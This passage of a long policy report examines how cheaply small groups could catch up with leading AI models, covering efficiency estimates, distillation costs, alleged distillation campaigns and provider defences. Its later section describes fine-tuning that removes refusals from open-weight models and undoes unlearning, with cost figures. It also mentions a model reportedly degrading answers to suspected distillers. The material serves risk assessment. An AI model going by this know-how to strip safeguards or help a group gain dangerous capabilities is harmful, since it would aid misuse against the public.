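The two numbers are close despite the disagreement. Shah stressed that he was predicting a benchmark result and that he expects true catch-up to be slower than his forecast implies.

The deadline has passed, but the current index cannot show whether the forecasts came true, because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests since 2025. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026) lists a top score of 53, shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which are far stronger than anything available a year earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead later that month with 58. No current model therefore reaches 65, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp exceeded that score on the old version. Both forecasts failed if judged literally on the new index,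 but this has nothing to do with training efficiency.

The forecasts are unresolved, but a fair test is still possible. Someone could run the ten benchmarks of 2025 on recent low-compute models, or look up DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new version and use it as the target. Either test would need good compute estimates for the models that used the least compute, and developers often do not publish enough information to make them.

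### Estimates in 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter article reviews the earlier research and gives a best guess that better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike most of the estimates it draws on, this one is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. It is one researcher's judgement, and the researcher says the numbers might change from day to day.

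| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | Scaling-law fit | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Most capable models, with *k* from three Llama families | Capability fitted to compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct result | Ten bands of capability | Line through cheapest models | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 (across bands) |
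| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Twelve score levels, 2023–2025 | Line through cheapest models | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted) | 2 to 200 around his own view of 20 (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Earlier estimates and case studies | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

These five measurements are not independent, because they share data and in some cases researchers. Agreement can also be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this happened with an earlier cluster of estimates near three- or fourfold a year. One was a guess about training by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Another described a different kind of efficiency, since it came from the falling price of running models, which the article attributes mostly to distillation.

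A tenfold cut in compute each year seems a reasonable central estimate for catching up with a recent model. Threefold is a sensible cautious estimate, because it is roughly what pretraining methods achieved on their own. Scher's 20-fold estimate is a plausible fast case, but his 57-fold estimate relies too heavily on one score level to use for planning.

A small group would probably do worse than these rates suggest. The line through the models trained with the least compute reflects the most efficient developer at each moment, often a company like DeepSeek or Alibaba with a large and experienced research staff. An average team needs more compute to get the same result, and it will fall further behind if the best developers stop publishing their methods.

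### Better data

Epoch AI argues that new algorithms cannot explain most of the progress in efficiency, using OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 as an example. The two models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold saving every year would imply a millionfold gain between them, yet their designs are broadly similar.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the gain came from better training data. Developers trained early language models on messy web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, choose the mix of data carefully and add artificial text written to teach the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data. But Millidge thinks algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, through reinforcement learning, new network designs and better ways of adjusting the weights.

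An experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Han in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) supports this view. They compared the effects of newer model recipes and newer data. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The data ranged from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger 2025 collection selected by a classifier trained to pick out the most useful text. Better data accounted for most of the improvement. Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude that work on the models themselves mattered much less.

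For a small group, progress in data can be easier to use than progress in algorithms. UltraFineWeb is a public dataset, so a group that downloads it benefits from years of filtering work for almost nothing. The expensive data that leading companies commission from specialist firms are not public. How quickly a small group catches up therefore depends partly on whether the best data stay private.

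### Gains that appear only in large runs

Better methods may also save more compute in large runs than in small ones. The 2024 scaling-law estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain these gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models and removed or replaced one improvement at a time to measure how much extra compute the older version needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together saved a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual savings would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the researchers could account for less than a factor of 100.

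They then compared designs across a range of sizes. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all modern language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. At a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. By extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure they use for notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed about 350-fold.

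A second change, with a much smaller effect, corrected a formula that had led developers to make their models too big for the amount of data they used. It too helped larger runs more, cutting the compute needed about 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. The other improvements cut it by a further factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, all the gains come to roughly 3,400-fold over the period, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over a decade was perhaps 20-fold, less than chips improved in the same time.

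The direction of this finding is more certain than its size. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older chips. The 2023 figures come from extending the curves far beyond the models the team trained. When the team varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The experiments also leave out post-training and everything developers have invented since 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later paper, says the evidence is conclusive that progress has favoured large runs, which seems too strong a claim to base on extrapolations like these.

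The finding also doesn't explain recent catch-up very well. A group that wants to match a model from 2026 will start with a Transformer, so it has nothing more to gain from abandoning LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress depends on the baseline. The efficiency of modern Transformers appears to grow by 63% a year as runs get larger when the baseline is an LSTM, but their advantage over a plain Transformer stays at twofold. Almost all the models in Scher's data were Transformers, yet the compute needed to match them fell 16-fold a year at the median. Better data, training in reasoning and the use of other models' outputs are more likely explanations for that fall.

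### What this means for small budgets

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers have gained more from better algorithms than smaller ones. But the developers they call small use much less compute than the groups considered here. At $3.92 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly thirty times the compute they assume for a notable model in 2023. Even the poorest of the three illustrative groups can therefore use the Transformer at a scale where its advantage is very large.

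Future methods may not help such a group much. Leading companies now train with well above the 10^25 FLOP of GPT-4, and they look for methods that work at that scale. Some of those methods may do little at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capability only if the developer has enough compute to use it. A group with less compute would then gain nothing from the algorithm, even if it could read every detail.

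In milder cases, catch-up would start fast and then slow down. Suppose a new method cuts compute tenfold for a run of 10^26 FLOP, 5.6-fold for 10^25 and 3.2-fold for 10^24, and that two more methods like it follow. The first reduces the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model to 10^25, the second to 1.8 × 10^24 and the third to about 5 × 10^23. If each method had cut compute tenfold at every scale, the requirement would be 10^23, a fifth of that. These numbers are invented, but any set of methods that saves less in smaller runs produces the same pattern, in which the requirement falls most slowly as it approaches the compute that $1 million can buy.

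Nobody has enough data to say how strong this effect is. Ho and colleagues wanted to test it in 2025 but had too few comparable models trained with very different amounts of compute. If it is strong, projecting a constant tenfold saving over several years will make small groups look closer to matching a leading model than they are.

Scale dependence would also affect attempts to slow the spread of capabilities by keeping new methods secret. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that limits on algorithmic progress will probably be ineffective without limits on compute. If existing methods save more compute as training runs grow, a developer who keeps adding compute becomes more efficient without any new methods. A group with a fixed budget gets this benefit only when compute becomes cheaper.

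## Distillation: training on a stronger model's outputs

Many developers who catch up with an older model train on text that a stronger model wrote, which is probably one reason why catch-up has been faster than progress in algorithms alone would suggest. Techzine dates this technique, called distillation, to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classification model could learn from labels that a larger one had produced. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used it to build DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than Google's BERT language model and kept 97% of its performance.

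AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In October 2024, OpenAI published instructions for customers to distil its models through its own service. The current dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission, and how much they gain by it.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model might put 90% on "Canberra", 7% on "Sydney" and very little on anything else. In ordinary training, the student sees only the token that actually followed in the text. If *q*(*v*) is the probability that the student gives to a token *v*, and *x* is the token that followed, training reduces

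−log *q*(*x*).

A student can instead match the teacher's full probability distribution. If *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for *v*, training then reduces

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity is smallest when the two distributions are identical. The student learns that "Canberra" is the likely answer, and also that "Sydney" is a much more reasonable mistake than "Tuesday". Each token of text therefore teaches it more than it would in ordinary training.

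Training on the teacher's written answers is simpler. The group sends the teacher questions, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes the student on them as it would on any other text. The student is trained only on the token the teacher chose at each step, not the alternatives, but the method works with any model that returns text. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to pass the abilities of its reasoning model R1 to smaller Qwen and Llama models.

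A student that learns only from the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempt at a task. The teacher then assigns a probability to each token of the attempt, and training makes the student less likely to repeat tokens to which the teacher gave a low probability. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole attempt. Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models says this method took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. This is a company's claim about its own models, and the saving applies to one stage of post-training.

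The three methods need different things from the teacher:

| Method | What the group needs | From a hosted teacher | From an open-weight teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the distribution | A probability for every possible next token | Not in full | Yes |
| Training on written answers | Text, preferably with the reasoning behind it | Text, usually without the full reasoning | Text and reasoning |
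| Grading the student's attempts | A probability for every token the student wrote | At most an overall mark or comments | Yes |

A provider can withhold the teacher's output probabilities and lose little, because most customers only want text. But someone who holds the teacher's weights can read every number the model computes, including these probabilities.

A hosted model can still grade more crudely, by scoring an answer against a list of criteria. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using its Claude model this way to produce scores for reinforcement learning. A single score gives the student model far less to learn from than a probability for every token.

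### When distillation beats ordinary training

A teacher costs compute to run, and a developer could spend that compute on training the student for longer. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this trade-off by training students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used full distributions and fitted an equation for the student's loss, which has the form

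*L_S* = *L_T* + *g*(*N_S*, *D_S*, *L_T*).

*L_S* is the student's loss and *L_T* is the teacher's. The term *g* depends on how well the student can mimic the teacher, and it shrinks as the student's parameters *N_S* and training tokens *D_S* increase. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through *L_T*. A better teacher generally helps up to a point, after which the student can no longer mimic it and gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

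Distillation beat ordinary training for the same compute only under two conditions. The student's training compute had to stay below the level at which ordinary training caught up, which was higher for larger students. The teacher also had to exist already or have other uses that justified training it. A developer that had no teacher and needed only one model did better to train that model directly.

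Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 60 billion, on 200 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the teacher takes about two:

- Training the student: 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP
- Running the teacher: 2 × (6 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP
- Total: 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The same total would train the student on 600 billion tokens without distillation. Distillation is worthwhile here only if the teacher's probabilities make up for the student training on a third as much text.

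A small group meets both conditions, because it has little compute and somebody else has already paid to train its teacher. That supports the second premise of the argument against access controls, that existing models make matching cheaper. However, Busbridge and colleagues studied pretraining on English web pages and measured how well the students predicted text, so the equation doesn't estimate how much a group would save by post-training on written answers collected from a hosted model.

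### What the tokens cost

In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh roughly estimates that buying enough output to distill a leading hosted model would cost $25 million. He assumes that a developer needs 1 trillion tokens, at the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. He says he has no idea whether 1 trillion is the right number.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two smaller token counts for comparison. DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on about 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI also guesses that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

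| Tokens | Cost at $25 per million | Where the quantity comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | $100,000 | DeepSeek's R1 students |
| 100 billion | $2.5 million | A tenth of Dwarkesh's guess, and Epoch AI's guess for MiniMax |
| 1 trillion | $25 million | Dwarkesh's guess |
| 10 trillion | $250 million | Ten times Dwarkesh's guess |

A group that spent its whole budget on tokens could buy 40 billion with $1 million, 400 billion with $10 million and 4 trillion with $100 million. The $1 million budget would cover ten data sets like the one used to train the R1 students, but less than a tenth of Dwarkesh's figure. If distillation actually requires 10 trillion tokens, none of the three groups could afford it.

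Buying the stronger model's output tokens costs much more than training on them. At $3.92 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, training a student with 30 billion parameters costs about $0.49 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the price of the tokens themselves. These figures assume that the student reads each token once and that the group starts from a downloaded base model. They exclude failed attempts and the work of writing good questions.

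Very small data sets can be useful too. A Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. At Opus 4.6's price, generating that many examples of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $1,300. A set of this size can teach a style of reasoning or improve a narrow skill, but nobody would expect it to transfer all of the teacher's abilities.

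### The alleged campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, all three targeted Claude's strongest skills, including reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It says it discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

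A larger accusation followed in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest such attack it knew of.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader claim. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names these four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

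Nobody outside the accusing organisations can check most of this. Anthropic explains in general terms how it identified the companies, but its announcement includes no records outsiders could examine. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its models harder to copy. The agencies' advisory has some odd details. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though it is an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download.

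When US officials raised the general charge at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign against distillation as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

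The accused are all companies with experienced researchers and large amounts of compute, though much less than their American competitors have. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, but that both still spent more on experiments than on final training runs. If the accusations are true, a determined company can collect millions of answers before a provider stops it. That would not show whether a small group with $1 million could turn those answers into a strong model.

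### How much distillation adds

The US government has made the strongest claims about distillation's effect. One US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

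Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models and post-training, also thinks the effect is smaller. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that developers mainly use a stronger model's answers early in post-training, when they fine-tune on perhaps a million questions with good answers. This helps most when a model enters a new field. For example, a developer far behind on CritPt, a physics benchmark, could collect a leading model's solutions to get its own model started. The developer would still have a great deal of work to do, including collecting more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning.

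The analyst Ben Thompson had written that companies were also distilling during reinforcement learning, and that this was making distillation more important. Lambert replies that using the strongest hosted models as graders would cost too much and help too little. He accepts Anthropic's report that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, but thinks there were too few samples to have much effect. He expects distillation to matter less over time because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

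US agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect as a teacher. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but the problems with dates elsewhere in their advisory are a reason for caution. Moonshot could also have collected the data and gained little from it.

Distillation mainly helps developers that are behind, because they have a stronger model to copy. Better algorithms help both the leaders and developers with little compute, and researchers and ideas move in both directions between them. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer that is behind come close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

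The evidence for "several times" is thin, as Epoch AI admits. Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they came from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

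The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 lose more of its performance as they get smaller. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
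| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundred on MATH. The reduction is much larger for a developer who cares about only a few tasks, and a group planning one kind of harm does not need a model that is good at everything. But both benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model does long practical tasks.

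Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is more dismissive. He told Semafor that distillation is a shortcut that often leads to a dead end, because you have "stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge". He says Microsoft doesn't use it to build its own models. Semafor's reporter adds that distilled models will eventually fall behind on general work, because outsiders cannot know what a leading company prioritised in its training data. The reporter cites strong demand for the most advanced models as a possible sign of this.

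Demand is poor evidence here, since customers may prefer a leading model for many reasons. Microsoft also competes with the cheap models that Suleyman was criticising. Still, he has a point about developers who want to lead. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make the next breakthrough. That risk matters less to a small group, and Semafor's reporter acknowledges that distillation can work well for small models with specific tasks.

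Distillation probably saves a lot of compute for a small group that wants a narrow capability, and perhaps cuts the compute needed for broad ability by a factor of a few. Multiplying these savings by the catch-up rates in the previous section would count some of them twice, because some of the models behind those rates had already trained on other models' outputs.

### Hidden reasoning and detection

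Providers have made hosted models less useful for distillation. A reasoning model's intermediate steps are especially useful for training because they show how it reached an answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded, calls these steps a prime target and says companies typically obscure them. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

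Dwarkesh doubts that hiding the steps will be enough. The hidden steps are ordinary text, so similar explanations can appear in a model's visible answers, and a developer could spend extra compute trying to reconstruct what is missing. He thinks the most valuable thing to copy is how an agent uses tools, which customers can see when the agent edits files and runs commands on their computers. The provider could move all of that work to its own machines, but many customers would not want that.

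Providers also try to detect when someone is collecting outputs for distillation. Anthropic says that a single request from a distiller may look harmless, but thousands of similar requests aimed at the same skill form a recognisable pattern. It has built classifiers to find these patterns, tightened identity checks for some kinds of account and begun sharing information with other companies. Larger campaigns are easier to notice, so these measures should work better against a company seeking broad ability than against a group seeking a narrow one. Even so, the smallest campaign Anthropic reported involved about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1% of the total across all the campaigns it reported.

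A provider can also leave a suspected distiller's account open and make the model's answers less useful for training. According to Techzine, Claude Fable 5 conceals how it reaches its answers and becomes deliberately unhelpful when it detects distillation. The US agencies similarly advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, which would make the collected data less valuable. The risk is that a provider could sometimes mistake an honest customer for a distiller and give them worse answers without telling them. Anthropic says it wants safeguards that do not reduce quality for legitimate customers.

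Some of the data reaches other companies through normal business. Dwarkesh gives the example of a coding product that runs on a hosted model. The product's developer can see the model's attempts and the code that the user finally accepted. It can then train its own model to produce the accepted version directly, and the result might even be better than the original model at that task. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes buying other people's conversations with a model as a route that is hard to close.

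The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judges current defences insufficient. But a provider can limit what distillers learn even if it doesn't detect all of them. As long as a hosted model refuses to help with biological weapons, it gives a distiller no examples of such help. General skill in reasoning and coding can still pass to the student, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a copy may have the teacher's capabilities without its safety measures. A group with such a copy would still need to get the dangerous knowledge elsewhere. A provider can also keep its strongest model private or offer it only to selected customers, which Epoch AI lists among the limits on distillation.

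### The US memorandum of April 2026

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models* (NSTM-4). In it, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". But Asia Times quotes him as writing that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they let foreign companies offer products that look comparable on selected benchmarks at a much lower cost. ASIS International quotes him as adding that distillation lets those companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

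Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments. The government would share information with US companies about foreign actors and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold those actors accountable.

Congress was considering stronger measures. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would create a public list of entities responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and trade restrictions would be "on the table".

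The administration does not want to restrict distillation in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, which he contrasted with covert, large-scale copying. Sanctions might deter a company that sells products abroad and buys American technology, but they would probably matter less to a small group that wants a model for its own use and does not plan to announce it. The commitment to better information sharing among providers is more relevant to such a group, but it helps only while the group needs a provider.

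### When the teacher is an open-weight model

A group that downloads its teacher model can use all three methods. It can read the full probability distribution, keep every reasoning step and have the teacher grade each token of the student's attempts. No provider sees the group's questions, limits their number or changes the answers.

A group that runs the teacher itself would also pay less per token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. On H100s at $3.92 an hour and 40% of peak speed, a million tokens would cost about $0.20. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of that efficiency, a million tokens would cost about $2, and Dwarkesh's trillion tokens would cost $2 million instead of $25 million. Grading the student's attempts would cost less than writing new answers, because the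 teacher can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. These rough figures assume the group keeps its chips busy.

An open-weight model is usually weaker than the best hosted model, but it may not be a worse teacher. Lambert reports that projects which publish their full training methods have struggled to benefit from the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. He thinks open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them and experiment freely. According to Hugging Face, large developers such as DeepSeek and Nvidia now train several specialist models and distil them into a single student. These specialists are usually no larger than the student, but each needs its own reinforcement learning, so the method does not remove that expense.

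A group that already has the teacher's weights could simply run the teacher, so distillation is mainly useful for producing a smaller model that needs less hardware, or for combining skills from several models. It is unlikely to take the group far beyond what its teachers can do. That would require further training or a stronger teacher, and the strongest teachers are generally hosted. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the leading models by a roughly constant lag, and says the future gap depends partly on which companies continue to publish their weights.

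The alleged campaigns could therefore help a small group that had no part in them. If a large company distils a hosted model and publishes the result, anyone who downloads it gets some of the hosted model's abilities. Anthropic itself warns that the risk multiplies when developers release distilled models openly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. If the US agencies are right about its training data, anyone who downloads it gets some benefit from Fable 5 without sending Anthropic a request. If Lambert is right, that benefit is negligible, but the downloader still gets a strong model whose outputs can be used to train others.

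## Adding capabilities to a model that is already downloadable

If an open-weight model does a task badly or not at all, a group that downloads it can train it further to add the knowledge or skill it needs. This is called adaptation. The training material can be a stronger model's answers, as in distillation, or it can be scientific text, computer code or tasks that a program can score. The group pays only for the additional training.

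### Removing refusals and adding ability

A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the information needed to answer it. Training the model to comply makes that information available but adds no new information, so such training does not count as adaptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists undoing a model's safety training separately from training it for harmful uses.

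A model can score higher on a test after further training because it has stopped refusing to answer, even if it has learned nothing new. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and it did about as well as before on general science questions. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training it scored above the human expert baseline, but much of that gain came from ability the model already had.

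Besides training a model to refuse, some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most several hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing unlearning techniques. It suggests that methods applied after pretraining rarely change a model's knowledge deeply enough to prevent this. Undoing unlearning is therefore closer to removing refusals than to teaching the model something new. To measure how much training it takes to add new knowledge, researchers need a model that never learned it.

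### Why adaptation costs so little

A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is a small number that the developer chooses. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, the sum is:

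- Full update: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- Low-rank update: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers
- Share: 65,536 ÷ 16,777,216 = 0.4%

The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, but it can change *W* in only eight independent directions. That is often enough to redirect skills a model already has, but it may be more limiting when the model must learn many new facts. The share of parameters trained can be much smaller in very large models. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) cites a result in which LoRA cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of about ten thousand.

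A low-rank update (LoRA) saves only about a third of the compute for each token, because the model still has to process the token with all its weights and pass the error back through them. It saves more memory, because training stores several extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts few. Chan and colleagues report that combining LoRA with less precise storage of the frozen weights reduced memory needs 15-fold, which lets a group use fewer chips.

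Adapting a model is cheap mainly because it takes little data. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and later trained them further on about 300 million. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute for one of those further runs at about $50. Pretraining used about 1,800 times as many tokens, so at the same price per token it would have cost about $90,000.

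DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so training it on a billion more tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP. At $3.92 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, that would cost about $600. A full pretraining run of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP costs $10.3 million at that price. The $600 figure is for a group that has enough chips to hold the model, uses them efficiently, and already has a billion tokens worth training on.

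Reinforcement learning costs more, because the model has to write many attempts at each task before training can reward the good ones. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a compute budget of at least $1 million. Adaptation can cost anywhere from tens of dollars to millions, depending on the method and the model's size.

### Cheaper fine-tuning and shared costs

Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that downloadable models would become more hazardous as fine-tuning became cheaper and as many people shared its cost. They attributed the cheaper fine-tuning to low-rank updates, more efficient algorithms and artificial training data.

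Chan and colleagues connect cheaper fine-tuning to deliberate misuse, using the example of small non-state groups that want to carry out chemical attacks. Cheaper fine-tuning would not change what a group hopes to gain from an attack, but guidance from a tuned model could make an attack easier to attempt. Some groups that would otherwise have given up may then go ahead. Governments could use cheaper fine-tuning too, but Chan and colleagues doubt that it would help them much in deterring attackers. Governments often fail to identify an attacker because they lack sensors in the right places, which better models do not supply, and punishing an attacker abroad runs into problems of jurisdiction.

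Models are harder to oversee when people share the cost of training them. People could train a model together over ordinary internet connections. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, this took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a data centre, although the network was 100 times slower. People could also fine-tune copies of the same model separately and then combine them, such as one that knows a language and one that can do a task, though Chan and colleagues call doing this on a large scale highly speculative. Many more capable models might then appear, some from anonymous developers, and each would need expensive safety testing.

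They also consider the objection that fine-tuning will not matter for long because pretraining is becoming cheap. They reply that if GPT-4 cost $100 million and the cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. But a tenfold yearly saving now seems a reasonable central estimate for catch-up, and at that rate it would take five years if chip prices stayed the same. That weakens their reply, but downloadable models would still give a group several years' head start.

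The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that compute is what limits attackers. For a group with $1 million, cutting a fine-tuning bill from $600 to $60 makes little difference. The price matters more to individuals, and to groups that want to use reinforcement learning on a large model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that expertise may be the main obstacle for some groups. They expect published tutorials and software to solve most of the programming problems, but they are unsure whether attackers could find the right data. Some practical laboratory knowledge may not be written down anywhere. Removing safeguards needs no such data, so they are much more confident that it is cheap.

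### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

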